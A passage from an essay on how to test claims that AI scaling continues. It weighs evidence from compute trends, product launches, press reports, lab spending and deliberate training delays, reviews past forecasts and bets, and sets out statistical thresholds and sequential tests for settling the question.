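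These forecasts assume that experiment compute is the only limit on better methods. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving compute growth would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change a great deal, but Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility and warn that the model would stop working if AI labour began to drive progress by itself.

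Progress since then already fits the model poorly. The model assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, but METR's revised estimate for the period since 2024 is 89 days, about 2.4 times as fast. For the horizon to have kept growing in proportion to compute, research compute would also have had to double 2.4 times as fast, growing about 28-fold a year instead of fourfold. METR found no such acceleration in training compute at Anthropic, and attributes most of the company's faster progress to AI assistance, which the model leaves out. Experiment compute may have grown faster than training compute, but the simplest interpretation is that the horizon no longer grows in proportion to compute.

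AI assistance also makes a future slowdown in compute growth harder to interpret. If compute growth halved while AI assistance improved, the two effects could cancel, and steady progress would wrongly suggest that compute had never mattered. Comparing two companies with equally good AI assistance would help if a chip shortage slowed compute growth at only one of them. The capability gap between them should then widen if compute matters.

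The reason for the slowdown also matters. A shortage of chips or electricity works well as a natural experiment because it has little to do with how well the latest models turned out. If a company cuts its compute because the last model disappointed, slow progress caused the cut and can't be counted as its effect. Deliberate pauses are better in this respect but have so far been short. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If compute grows fourfold a year, six weeks of growth adds only about 17%, far too little to detect in any capability measure.

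Even a long slowdown in compute growth would take time to produce a clear result. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows almost 11 times. If compute growth halves and the model is right, the horizon doubles every 14 months and grows 3.3 times. The two predictions differ by a factor of about 3.3, while METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. To tell them apart, the parties would need more precise measurements of long tasks, several models from each company, or more than two years. They would also need the companies to disclose training and experiment compute separately, because a slowdown in one could hide growth in the other.

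## Product launches, press reports and laboratory spending

People who argue about scaling mostly judge it by new products, what insiders tell reporters and how much money AI companies spend. Few consult compute records or capability indices. Scaling affects product launches, press reports and spending, but so do prices, competition and the law.

### The wall of November 2024

Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* relays a report by The Information from early November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, had fallen short of expectations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May to expect a model significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who used Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks, possibly no better at coding, and perhaps more expensive to run. The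 Information's sources blamed a shortage of good training text and said the synthetic text OpenAI added made Orion resemble the older models.

Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg published similar accounts of other leading companies, including Google and Anthropic. Reuters also interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, who said that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. He described the 2010s as the age of scaling and said "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". Gary Marcus, a critic who had warned of a wall since 2022, told TIME that the field had hit it. Altman posted that there was no wall, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws.

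These people were mostly talking about different things. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the loss claim, the OpenAI employees described one model's performance, and Sutskever meant one stage of training. All three could have been right. Only Marcus's prediction of a wall was about AI progress in general, and it gave no date. GPT-4 came out after he made it, and Marcus admitted to TIME that there had been some more progress before the wall and that he hadn't known when it would come.

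Both sides also had money at stake. As TIME pointed out, Sutskever's new company had less funding and computing power than its rivals, so it would benefit if size stopped mattering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would have failed deeply if it couldn't produce more powerful models.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave TIME a less dramatic explanation for the headlines about scaling's apparent failure. GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3 and used roughly 100 times the compute. GPT-4 was only 19 months old, and nobody had yet been able to test another hundredfold increase, which could require a million processors. The largest single supercomputer of this kind had about 100,000. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla also had the impression that they had expected the next models to write a PhD thesis, an expectation that even a greatly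 improved model could fail to meet.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The leaks had been fairly accurate, since it scored below the older o1 despite its record low loss, and it disappointed most users.

GPT-5 followed in August, after more than two years of speculation about a model with that name. On launch day, the software that routed questions to a fast model or a reasoning model broke down, so some users got worse answers than GPT-5 could give. Others complained that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, which they liked, and the company brought it back for paying customers. Many commentators took the lukewarm reception as further evidence that scaling was over.

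GPT-5 scored about 3 points higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. But GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from June 2024. The launch looked small because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 4 points higher than GPT-5, almost exactly the gain expected over that interval from a trend of 14 points a year.

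Over a longer period, progress appears even less to have stalled. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Those two earlier years include the reports of November 2024 and both disappointing launches.

The reporters were right about Orion, but the people who inferred a general stall were wrong. Obsolete was closer at the time when it suggested that the returns to larger pretraining runs were levelling off, but that reasoning models such as o1 might get around the problem. Even the narrower claim about pretraining remains unproven, because OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had warned in TIME that a few months might be too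 short to judge, since extremely rapid gains could follow a plateau.

### Why a launch is a poor measurement

Companies choose which model gets a flagship name, and that choice could affect how a launch is received even if the models are the same. If OpenAI had sold o1 as GPT-5 in December 2024, the new flagship would have beaten GPT-4o by 15.5 points on Anthropic's index after seven months, and commentators might have celebrated.

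The company also decides how often to release. At 14 points a year, a developer that launches every four months improves by less than 5 points each time, while one that waits 33 months, as OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, improves by about 38. Frequent launches therefore look disappointing even when progress is steady. Comparing the best scores on fixed dates avoids this problem and removes the need to decide which release counts as the next generation.

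Cost also affects which models companies release. OpenAI charged about a quarter as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4, and many customers preferred a cheaper model to a slightly better one. In 2024, Anthropic improved its medium-sized model, Sonnet, until it surpassed the company's largest, Opus. TIME noted that Anthropic had promised a new Opus for later that year, but that Amodei now declined to say when it would come. Outsiders could not tell whether the large model had disappointed or whether Anthropic thought too few customers would pay for it.

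Finally, companies hold models back for reasons other than weak capability. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but kept it for safety testing, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. The delay isn't always long. Amodei said in a May 2024 interview, reproduced in TIME's *Anthropic's CEO on Being an Underdog, AI Safety, and Economic Inequality*, that Anthropic did not have a year of unreleased secrets. But in 2026 it held Mythos back from February to June, by Amodei's account in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that September because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

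The scores that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts show how far the public record can trail the private one:

| Month in 2026 | Released model | Its AECI score | Internal model's AECI score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Between August and November, the released models gained 4.8 points and the internal ones 10.5. Three months is too short to establish a trend, but anyone who saw only the released models would have missed more than half of the rise. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

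A constant delay before release would do little harm, because it would only shift the public curve by a few months, but a changing delay alters the curve's slope. Suppose capability inside a company rises by 14 points in a year while the delay grows from two months to six. The public sees only eight months of progress that year, or 9.3 points, and an outsider would report a slowdown of a third. If the company later shortened the delay, the same outsider would report an acceleration.

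Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could score each model when its training ends and publish the date and score later, whether or not the company sells the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

### How far a launch should move anyone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling has stalled, and then a flagship model disappoints. The probabilities in this example are invented.

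In this example, half of all launches disappoint because of ordinary problems, such as a broken feature, an excessive price or inflated expectations. If scaling continues, the other half impress people. If scaling has stalled, better methods still make half of the remaining launches impressive, so 75% of all launches disappoint. A disappointing launch is therefore 1.5 times as likely if scaling has stalled as if it continues (a likelihood ratio of 75/50). Seeing one raises the odds of a stall from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, or from a probability of 20% to 27%.

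An impressive launch would be somewhat better evidence, because ordinary problems can easily make a strong model look weak but rarely do the reverse. Such a launch has a probability of 25% after a stall and 50% otherwise, so it would halve the odds of a stall and lower its probability to 11%.

Suppose three news outlets report disappointment inside the laboratories. Each would publish such a story with probability 80% if scaling had stalled and 40% if it hadn't. If the outlets reached their conclusions independently, all three stories together are 8 times as likely if scaling had stalled as if it hadn't (0.8³ against 0.4³), which would raise the probability of a stall from 20% to 67%.

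But if all three print the same rumour, which circulates with the same probabilities as a single story, the ratio is only 2 and the probability of a stall rises to 33%.

| Observation | Probability after a stall | Probability if scaling continues | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a stall, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disappointing launch | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| An impressive launch | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 11% |
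| Three independent reports | 51.2% | 6.4% | 8 | 67% |
| Three reports of one rumour | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| An executive denies a stall | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 19% |
| An executive admits a stall | 10% | 1% | 10 | 71% |

Claims from people with a shared interest, like reports based on the same rumour, are not fully independent evidence. If three founders of small companies would all gain from the end of scaling, the same motive might lead all of them to announce it, so the second and third announcements add little to the first. The heads of large laboratories have the opposite motive. An executive who needs investors will nearly always deny a stall, so a denial barely changes the odds that one has occurred, but an admission would be strong evidence of it.

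The employees who described Orion's weaknesses in November 2024 were speaking against their employer's interest, which made their accounts more credible than Altman's denial or Sutskever's claim of a plateau. Sutskever's claim gains some credibility because it contradicted his long-held public position, but it also suited his new business. The three news reports were probably neither fully independent nor all based on a single rumour. Reuters had three sources of its own, but some of them may have known about the same model.

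### What spending can show

In June 2024, *Obsolete* predicted that investment in AI companies would collapse if deep learning hit a wall, because investors were paying for expected improvements. Investment hasn't collapsed. Anthropic's November 2026 stock offering, the largest on record, raised $81 billion, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is some evidence against a wall, but investors and companies have several other reasons to keep paying.

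Laboratory spending can stay high for reasons other than continued scaling, and the most important is demand for existing models. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, mostly from businesses that build its models into their own products. A company whose sales triple in four months needs more chips to serve its customers, even if it never trains a larger model. Rivalry also keeps spending high, because a company that stops first may lose its customers if scaling continues. And some of this year's spending pays for buildings, chips and electricity that companies ordered years ago, when they knew less about how well larger models would work.

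A stall in pretraining could even raise spending. Obsolete points out that reasoning models use more compute for each answer, so if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models, companies might build more data centres to run reasoning models for longer. Microsoft's plan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was therefore hard to interpret as evidence for or against a plateau.

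Spending would be easier to interpret if companies published what they used the compute for. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Only a minority of the research compute went to the final training runs of released models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic used 6% of its research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026. That figure helps in judging a company's priorities, but a scaling test needs a different breakdown.

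To see why, suppose a company's compute budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion:

| Use of compute (invented figures) | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $4 billion | $13 billion |
| Experiments | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Final training runs | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Anyone who saw only the total would expect a much larger model, and might announce a stall when none appeared. But the company never spent more on its final runs. (Cheaper chips could still have made those runs larger, so even this breakdown would have to include FLOP as well as dollars.)

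Falling investment is just as ambiguous. Higher interest rates can make a profitable data centre unaffordable, and a well-funded company may be unable to get chips or a grid connection. Lawmakers may restrict large training runs. Companies may also decide that further gains aren't worth the money, as processor makers did in the 2000s when they stopped competing on clock speed. That decision would count against the returns claim, but it would leave open whether a larger model would have performed better.

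Even for the returns claim, spending mostly shows what buyers expect. A direct test would compare what a larger model adds to revenue with what it adds to costs. Suppose a developer spends an extra $2 billion to train a larger model and an extra $1 billion to run it for two years. The returns claim fails for that model if it brings in less than $3 billion more than the smaller model would have. The company's overall profit can't settle this. Anthropic was still unprofitable in mid-2025, but its losses could have come from training the next model rather than from a poor return on the last one.

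Share prices are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day news broke that it had delayed its next pretraining run. Investors might have approved of the caution, or cared more about something else. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes also had to buy the shares at that day's close.

### When companies slow down on purpose

By autumn 2026, some people who had defended scaling were asking for less scaling. In September, Amodei called on developers to slow capability improvements without halting training. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed in November that each company commit to staying within limits based partly on pretraining loss until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

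In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law that would include speed limits on using AI to build its successors. He also discloses that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

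Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the same article notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. This makes it more likely that the company did delay a training run, whatever its reasons.

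If developers choose not to train a larger model, no result can fall short of the forecast, so the claim has not been refuted. A test therefore needs a third verdict, "not tested", besides "passed" and "failed". The parties should name the minimum growth in training compute that the test requires, and return this verdict if compute has grown by less when the deadline arrives. The verdict should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, because a model that was never trained can't count as a failure or as a success that safety concerns prevented.

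The reason for a pause still matters because it can bias the remaining evidence. Amodei's September essay cites drastically faster progress since the summer as one reason to slow down. If companies pause mainly when progress is fastest, the runs that go ahead will make scaling look weaker than it is. But a company might also cancel a large run after a disappointing trial and cite safety, which would keep a failure off the record and make scaling look stronger than it is. The parties could therefore accept a safety pause as an excuse only if the company registered it before any trial results came in. Other companies' runs should continue to count.

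Milder forms of restraint are a bigger problem because they distort the measurements instead of ending them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying the pretraining run by six weeks sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If it is roughly right, a longer delay of the same kind could leave the largest training run unchanged while capability kept rising. That would look like evidence against the frontier-trend claim, even though a scheduling decision caused it.

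Waiting periods affect research methods rather than training compute. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Capability might then grow more slowly even if training compute stayed on trend, and a careless judge could mistake this for weaker returns to compute.

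A limit on pretraining loss would distort the record most. Companies that complied would report losses falling to the agreed value and staying there, which would look like a plateau. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects such a limit to push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Loss would then stay flat while capability rose, as in 2024 and 2025, but this time because of the agreed limit. Any test that uses published losses therefore needs a list of the limits in force, and should exclude a company's loss figures from the point its models reach a limit.

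## Setting the threshold before the evidence arrives

People have been attaching numbers and dates to predictions about AI for years, and several of those predictions have come due.

### Predictions that came due

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark of competition problems, started a contest for professional forecasters. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first predictions with the results. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, and the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. On a third benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist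 attempts to fool them, progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

The wording allowed a clear verdict, but the verdict on MATH depended on a single day. A model called Minerva set the 50.3% record on 30 June, the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic instead of far too cautious. Records move in jumps, so a test is safer if the result has to hold on several dates.

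The next round led to a dispute about whether models could use tools. The best MATH score at the June 2023 deadline was 69.6%, and soon afterwards GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a program that runs code. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one reader saw nothing in the question on the forecasting site Metaculus that excluded the higher score. Another replied that a comment on Metaculus had ruled out calculators since early 2022. The question itself did not say whether tools were allowed, which left a difference of almost 15 points open to dispute.

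Before making forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested their methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and measuring how well it predicted newer ones. The best method used release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict a benchmark score. It missed the leading models' results by about 8 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points when starting from pretraining compute. Release date reflects improvements in AI techniques as well as larger training runs, which probably explains its advantage for the leading models. Across all models, however, compute predicted scores better than release date did.

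They then forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems: 87% for the best publicly reported system and 54% for models run with simple software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best result at the end of 2025 near 80%, so the first forecast was about 7 points too high, close to the typical error in the backtest. Checking the second forecast would require running new models with the same simple software. The paper's list of contributions also gives the forecasts as 85% and 55%, a small difference that could change the outcome of a bet.

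One of their forecasts was too vague to be falsified within a useful time. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Slow progress could not falsify this forecast until that interval ended.

### Bets and markets

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". The bet is still open. Soon after it was made, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary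 Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

A panel of judges will settle this bet, but the wording leaves a lot to their judgment. They have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book, and whether a task that nobody attempted could have been done with about $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet also doesn't test whether capability scales with compute. If AI managed seven tasks, Marcus would win even if capability had risen exactly in step with compute.

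Questions that do mention a wall have mostly been worse. Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* defines a wall as progress much slower than in 2021 to 2023, and its creator will resolve it by judging the consensus of opinion. Traders argued about whether steady but slower improvement would count. A similar Manifold question, *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, states that its threshold for significant progress "cannot be provided in advance". Its answers also appear to be reversed, since it resolves to "no" if 2026 brought no significant progress.

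Precise wording doesn't help if nobody publishes the data. In Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models*, traders bet on whether any frontier model before 2026 used more compute for later training than for pretraining. Traders suggested Grok 4, but nobody could produce the FLOP figures. The market's creator reopened the question in January 2026 and will cancel it if the answer is still unclear at the end of the year.

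Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later led the re-examination of the Chinchilla fit, made a bet with better thresholds. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025. Most were measurable, such as 80% on the APPS programming benchmark, or a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. But one milestone was a training run that used 10^30 FLOP or $1 billion of hardware. A bet that counts compute as progress can't test whether compute causes progress.

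The best template for a scaling test is the Manifold question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* It specifies the data source, the closing date and the judge (the forecaster Eli Lifland), and includes rules for what happens if Epoch AI rescales the index or tests a model late. In April 2026, Manifold traders gave about a 73% chance to a score of 170 or more, which is roughly what Epoch AI's trend line predicts for the end of the year. The question tests the pace of progress but not its cause, because it doesn't mention compute.

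*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet in which the economist Benjamin Moll and an ally put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Without the reference to the peak, MacAskill's side could win because of a rebound from a deep recession.

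### From two predictions to a threshold

Most of these forecasters chose their thresholds by judgement. For a scaling test, the parties can calculate one in five steps.

1. **State what continued scaling predicts.** Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and stood at 162.0 on 9 June 2026, the date of the last record used to fit it.
2. **Choose the smallest slowdown that would matter.** Here it is a fall to half the old pace, or 7 points a year, the mirror image of the doubled slope in Anthropic's test. At 14 points a year the index gains another 40 points in under three years, while at 7 it takes almost six, a difference large enough to change most plans.
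3. **Estimate the noise**, meaning how far a single score is likely to land from the true trend.
4. **Set the error rates.** This example allows a false alarm rate of 5% and a 5% chance of missing a real stall.
5. **Solve for the date** on which the two predictions are far enough apart, and put the threshold between them.

The third step needs the most care. The 13 records behind Epoch AI's line scatter around it with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, but this understates the noise. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of benchmarks, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Recent models share many of those benchmarks, so their errors are partly correlated, and the shared part doesn't show up as scatter.

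Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record includes both kinds of error. On 9 June 2026 it was 8.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 if the errors follow a bell curve. (The range actually extends further above the line than below it, so one figure is a simplification.)

A bell-shaped error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time. The threshold must therefore lie at least that far below the prediction for continued scaling and at least that far above the prediction for a stall:

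required gap = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29 × 2.4 = 7.9 points

Here σ is the noise. The two predictions move apart by 14 − 7 = 7 points a year, so the gap takes about 13.5 months to reach the required 8 points or so. In late July 2027, the predicted value is about 178 if scaling continues and about 170 if it stalls, and the threshold is midway between them, at 174.

This calculation treats the slope of 14 as exact. When Epoch AI resampled the data behind its earlier estimate, the slope after the 2024 break ranged from 13 to 18 points a year in 90% of cases, which implies a standard error of about 1.5. After T years, that alone could put the forecast for continued scaling off by 1.5 × T points. The stall prediction has no such error, because 7 points a year is a definition. The required gap becomes

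required gap = 1.645 × (σ + √(σ² + u²T²))

where u is the standard error of the slope. Since the gap now depends on T, the waiting time has to be found by trial.

| Errors included | Progress stops | Half the old pace | Three quarters of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the line (1.2 points) | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| All noise in a score (2.4 points) | 7 months | 13.5 months | 27 months |
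| Noise in a score and in the slope | 7 months | 15.5 months | 54 months |

Uncertainty in the slope barely delays the detection of a complete stop, but it doubles the wait for a mild slowdown. If the slope's standard error is above about 2.1 points a year, no wait would be long enough to detect a 25% slowdown, because the error in the forecast would grow as fast as the gap between forecast and results. Someone who predicts a mild slowdown therefore needs a better measure or a longer past record.

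The test must also be able to reject the trend if progress speeds up. The parties could add a second threshold to detect progress of 21 points a year, as far above the old pace as 7 is below it. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, each threshold gets 2.5%, which replaces one of the factors of 1.645 with 1.96 and lengthens the wait to about 18 months. At the start of December 2027, a score below 176 would mean that progress had fallen behind the trend, and a score above 189 would mean that it had moved faster than the trend.

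### Attaching the threshold to compute

So far the thresholds test only the pace of progress. Under the frontier-trend claim, that pace depends on training compute, so the prediction has to change if compute doesn't grow as expected.

Suppose the index rose by 14 points a year while training compute grew fourfold annually, and the claim is that gains are proportional to the logarithm of compute. It then predicts about 23 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In a year when compute only doubled, it would predict 7 points, which would count as a stall under the simple test. The contract should therefore state the prediction in points per tenfold increase, and the parties should calculate the threshold only after they know how much compute grew. Calculating it later doesn't let anyone adjust the result, provided they fix the formula beforehand.

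Errors in compute estimates are much larger than the noise in the scores, and most recent closed models have no public estimate. For GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with an interval from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Across this tenfold range, the predicted score could vary by 23 points, almost three times the width of Epoch AI's range for the score itself. Outside estimates are too rough for this test, so the developer would have to report the ratio of the new model's compute to the old one's, even if it kept both totals secret.

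### Failing to detect growth is not evidence of no growth

Suppose the parties check after only six months, and the best score is 3.5 points above the starting value on the trend line. With noise of 2.4 points, the 90% interval for the true gain runs from −0.4 to 7.4. That interval includes both zero and 7, the full gain at the old pace, so the measurement came too early to distinguish no progress from progress at the old pace. A sceptic can truthfully report no statistically significant progress, and a believer can truthfully report no statistically significant slowdown.

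Ordinary significance tests make this mistake easy because the starting hypothesis stands unless the data contradict it, and weak data won't contradict any starting hypothesis. An equivalence test requires positive evidence for a claim of "no change" or "no growth". Whoever makes the claim first names a margin too small to matter, and the whole confidence interval must then fall within that margin.

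For scaling, the parties could agree on two such requirements. Anyone claiming that progress has stalled would have to show that the whole 90% interval for the pace lies below 7 points a year. A claim that progress has continued as before would require the whole interval to lie between 10.5 and 17.5, which is within a quarter of the old pace of 14. Over two years, noise of 2.4 points in the score adds noise of 1.2 points a year to the measured pace, so the interval extends about 2 points a year on either side of the estimate.

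| Gain in two years | Estimated pace | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4 a year | 2 to 6 | Stalled, although models still improved |
| 16 points | 8 a year | 6 to 10 | Slower than before, but a stall not established |
| 22 points | 11 a year | 9 to 13 | Slower than before, and not stalled |
| 28 points | 14 a year | 12 to 16 | Continued as before |

The 8-point gain is a stall by the agreed definition, even though a company could announce it as significant progress. It would pass an ordinary test for growth because the interval excludes zero.

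The requirement is equally strict for people who believe the claim. After one year, the interval extends almost 4 points either way, so it can't fit between 10.5 and 17.5, and no result could establish that scaling had continued as before. Even after two years, a true trend of 14 points a year would meet the requirement only about 80% of the time. This is another reason to wait until the calculated date. With a single threshold and 5% error on both sides, any score on that date contradicts at least one of the two predictions.

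### Looking before the deadline

Most people will check the scores before the 18 months are up, which does no harm unless a party may declare victory at any reading that falls below a threshold meant for a single reading. That raises the false alarm rate. With four independent readings and a 5% chance of error at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. With twelve monthly readings it is 46%. The real figures would be lower, because the same model often holds the record for several readings in a row, but still well above 5%.

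The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% false alarm allowance among the readings. With four planned readings, each gets 1.25%, and the total can't exceed 5% however the errors are related. The factor for false alarms rises from 1.645 to 2.24, so the gap required in the original example rises from 7.9 points to 9.3. A stall then takes about 16 months to detect reliably instead of 13.5, but an unmistakable collapse can end the test at the first reading.

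A sequential test uses the data more efficiently. After each new flagship model, the parties calculate the likelihood ratio for its score and multiply it by the ratios so far. They declare a stall if the product reaches 20, and declare that scaling has continued if it falls to 1/20. In the half-pace example, one model's ratio is

ratio = exp(7t × (M − S) / σ²)

where t is the time in years since the start, S is the model's score, and M is the score halfway between the two predictions for that date.

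Suppose a new model appears every three months and each one's score exactly matches the stall prediction. The first three have ratios of 1.3, 2.9 and 10.9. Their product is 41, so the parties would declare a stall after nine months. A test based on a single reading, designed for the same error rates, would take 13.5 months because it has to allow for an unlucky score and ignores the earlier models.

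The limit of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the results. If scaling continues, the product behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game, starting at 1 with an expected value that stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s, partly to let factories stop inspecting a batch as soon as the answer was clear.

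Multiplying the ratios assumes that the models' errors are independent, but they aren't when the scores depend on the same few hard benchmarks. The parties should therefore simulate the rule with realistic shared errors and raise the limit until false alarms fall below 5%. They also need to set a final date, because if the true pace is about 10.5 points a year, halfway between the two predictions, the product could stay between the limits for a long time. If it has reached neither limit by that date, the result is "undecided".

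### The trouble with record-setters

Epoch AI fits its line only to record-setting models, which is sensible for describing the frontier but distorts a test in three ways.

**The line runs above the standing record.** New records fall on the line on average, but the line then keeps rising while the record stays fixed until another model beats it. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the standing record averaged 1.1 points below the line. A judge who compares the best score on a fixed date with the line will therefore find a small shortfall even when the trend hasn't changed. In the single-threshold example, this would raise a planned false alarm rate of 5% to about 12%. The parties can remove the bias by fitting the line to the standing record on the first day of each month, so that the forecast and the later reading refer to the same quantity.

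**Record scores tend to be too high.** When several models are about equally good, the one with the highest measured score probably had a favourable error. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out within seven weeks in mid-2026 and scored within 1.5 points of one another, while the 90% interval for each is about 6 points wide. With five equal models and independent errors of 2 points, the top score would overstate their ability by about 2.3 points on average.

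If this overstatement were constant, it would raise the line without changing its slope. But the scores have become less precise as hard benchmarks have run short. Epoch AI's interval was 3.2 points wide for o3 in April 2025 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 fourteen months later. If five equally capable models were competing on each date, the loss of precision alone would add about 1 point to the apparent progress. Shared errors make the real effect smaller, but it would still tend to hide a slowdown.

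**Only record-setting models enter the fit.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored about 2 points below the line for their release dates, but neither set a record, so neither affected the slope. If progress stopped altogether, no new model would enter the fit and the line would keep its old slope indefinitely. A second fit to every flagship model from a fixed list of developers would also reflect disappointing releases. The contract should specify that the result is undecided if the two fits lead to different verdicts.

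### What to freeze

Costa lists what any dated AI forecast should report, including the exact target, the benchmark version, the software and budget behind each score, and a backtest fixed in advance. A contract between people who disagree also needs a way to settle disputes and a limit on excuses. Before the first new score arrives, the parties should fix the following:

- **Data source and version.** They should save a copy of the index, its benchmark list and the program that calculates it. If the maintainers later revise the index, the parties can rerun the saved version on new results.
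- **Models.** The contract names the developers and says whether unreleased models count. The Manifold question leaves it to the judge whether to include a model released in time but tested late. A fixed allowance, such as 60 days, would be harder to dispute.
- **Compute.** It states whether the figure covers pretraining, reinforcement learning or all research, who supplies it, and the growth below which the verdict is "not tested".
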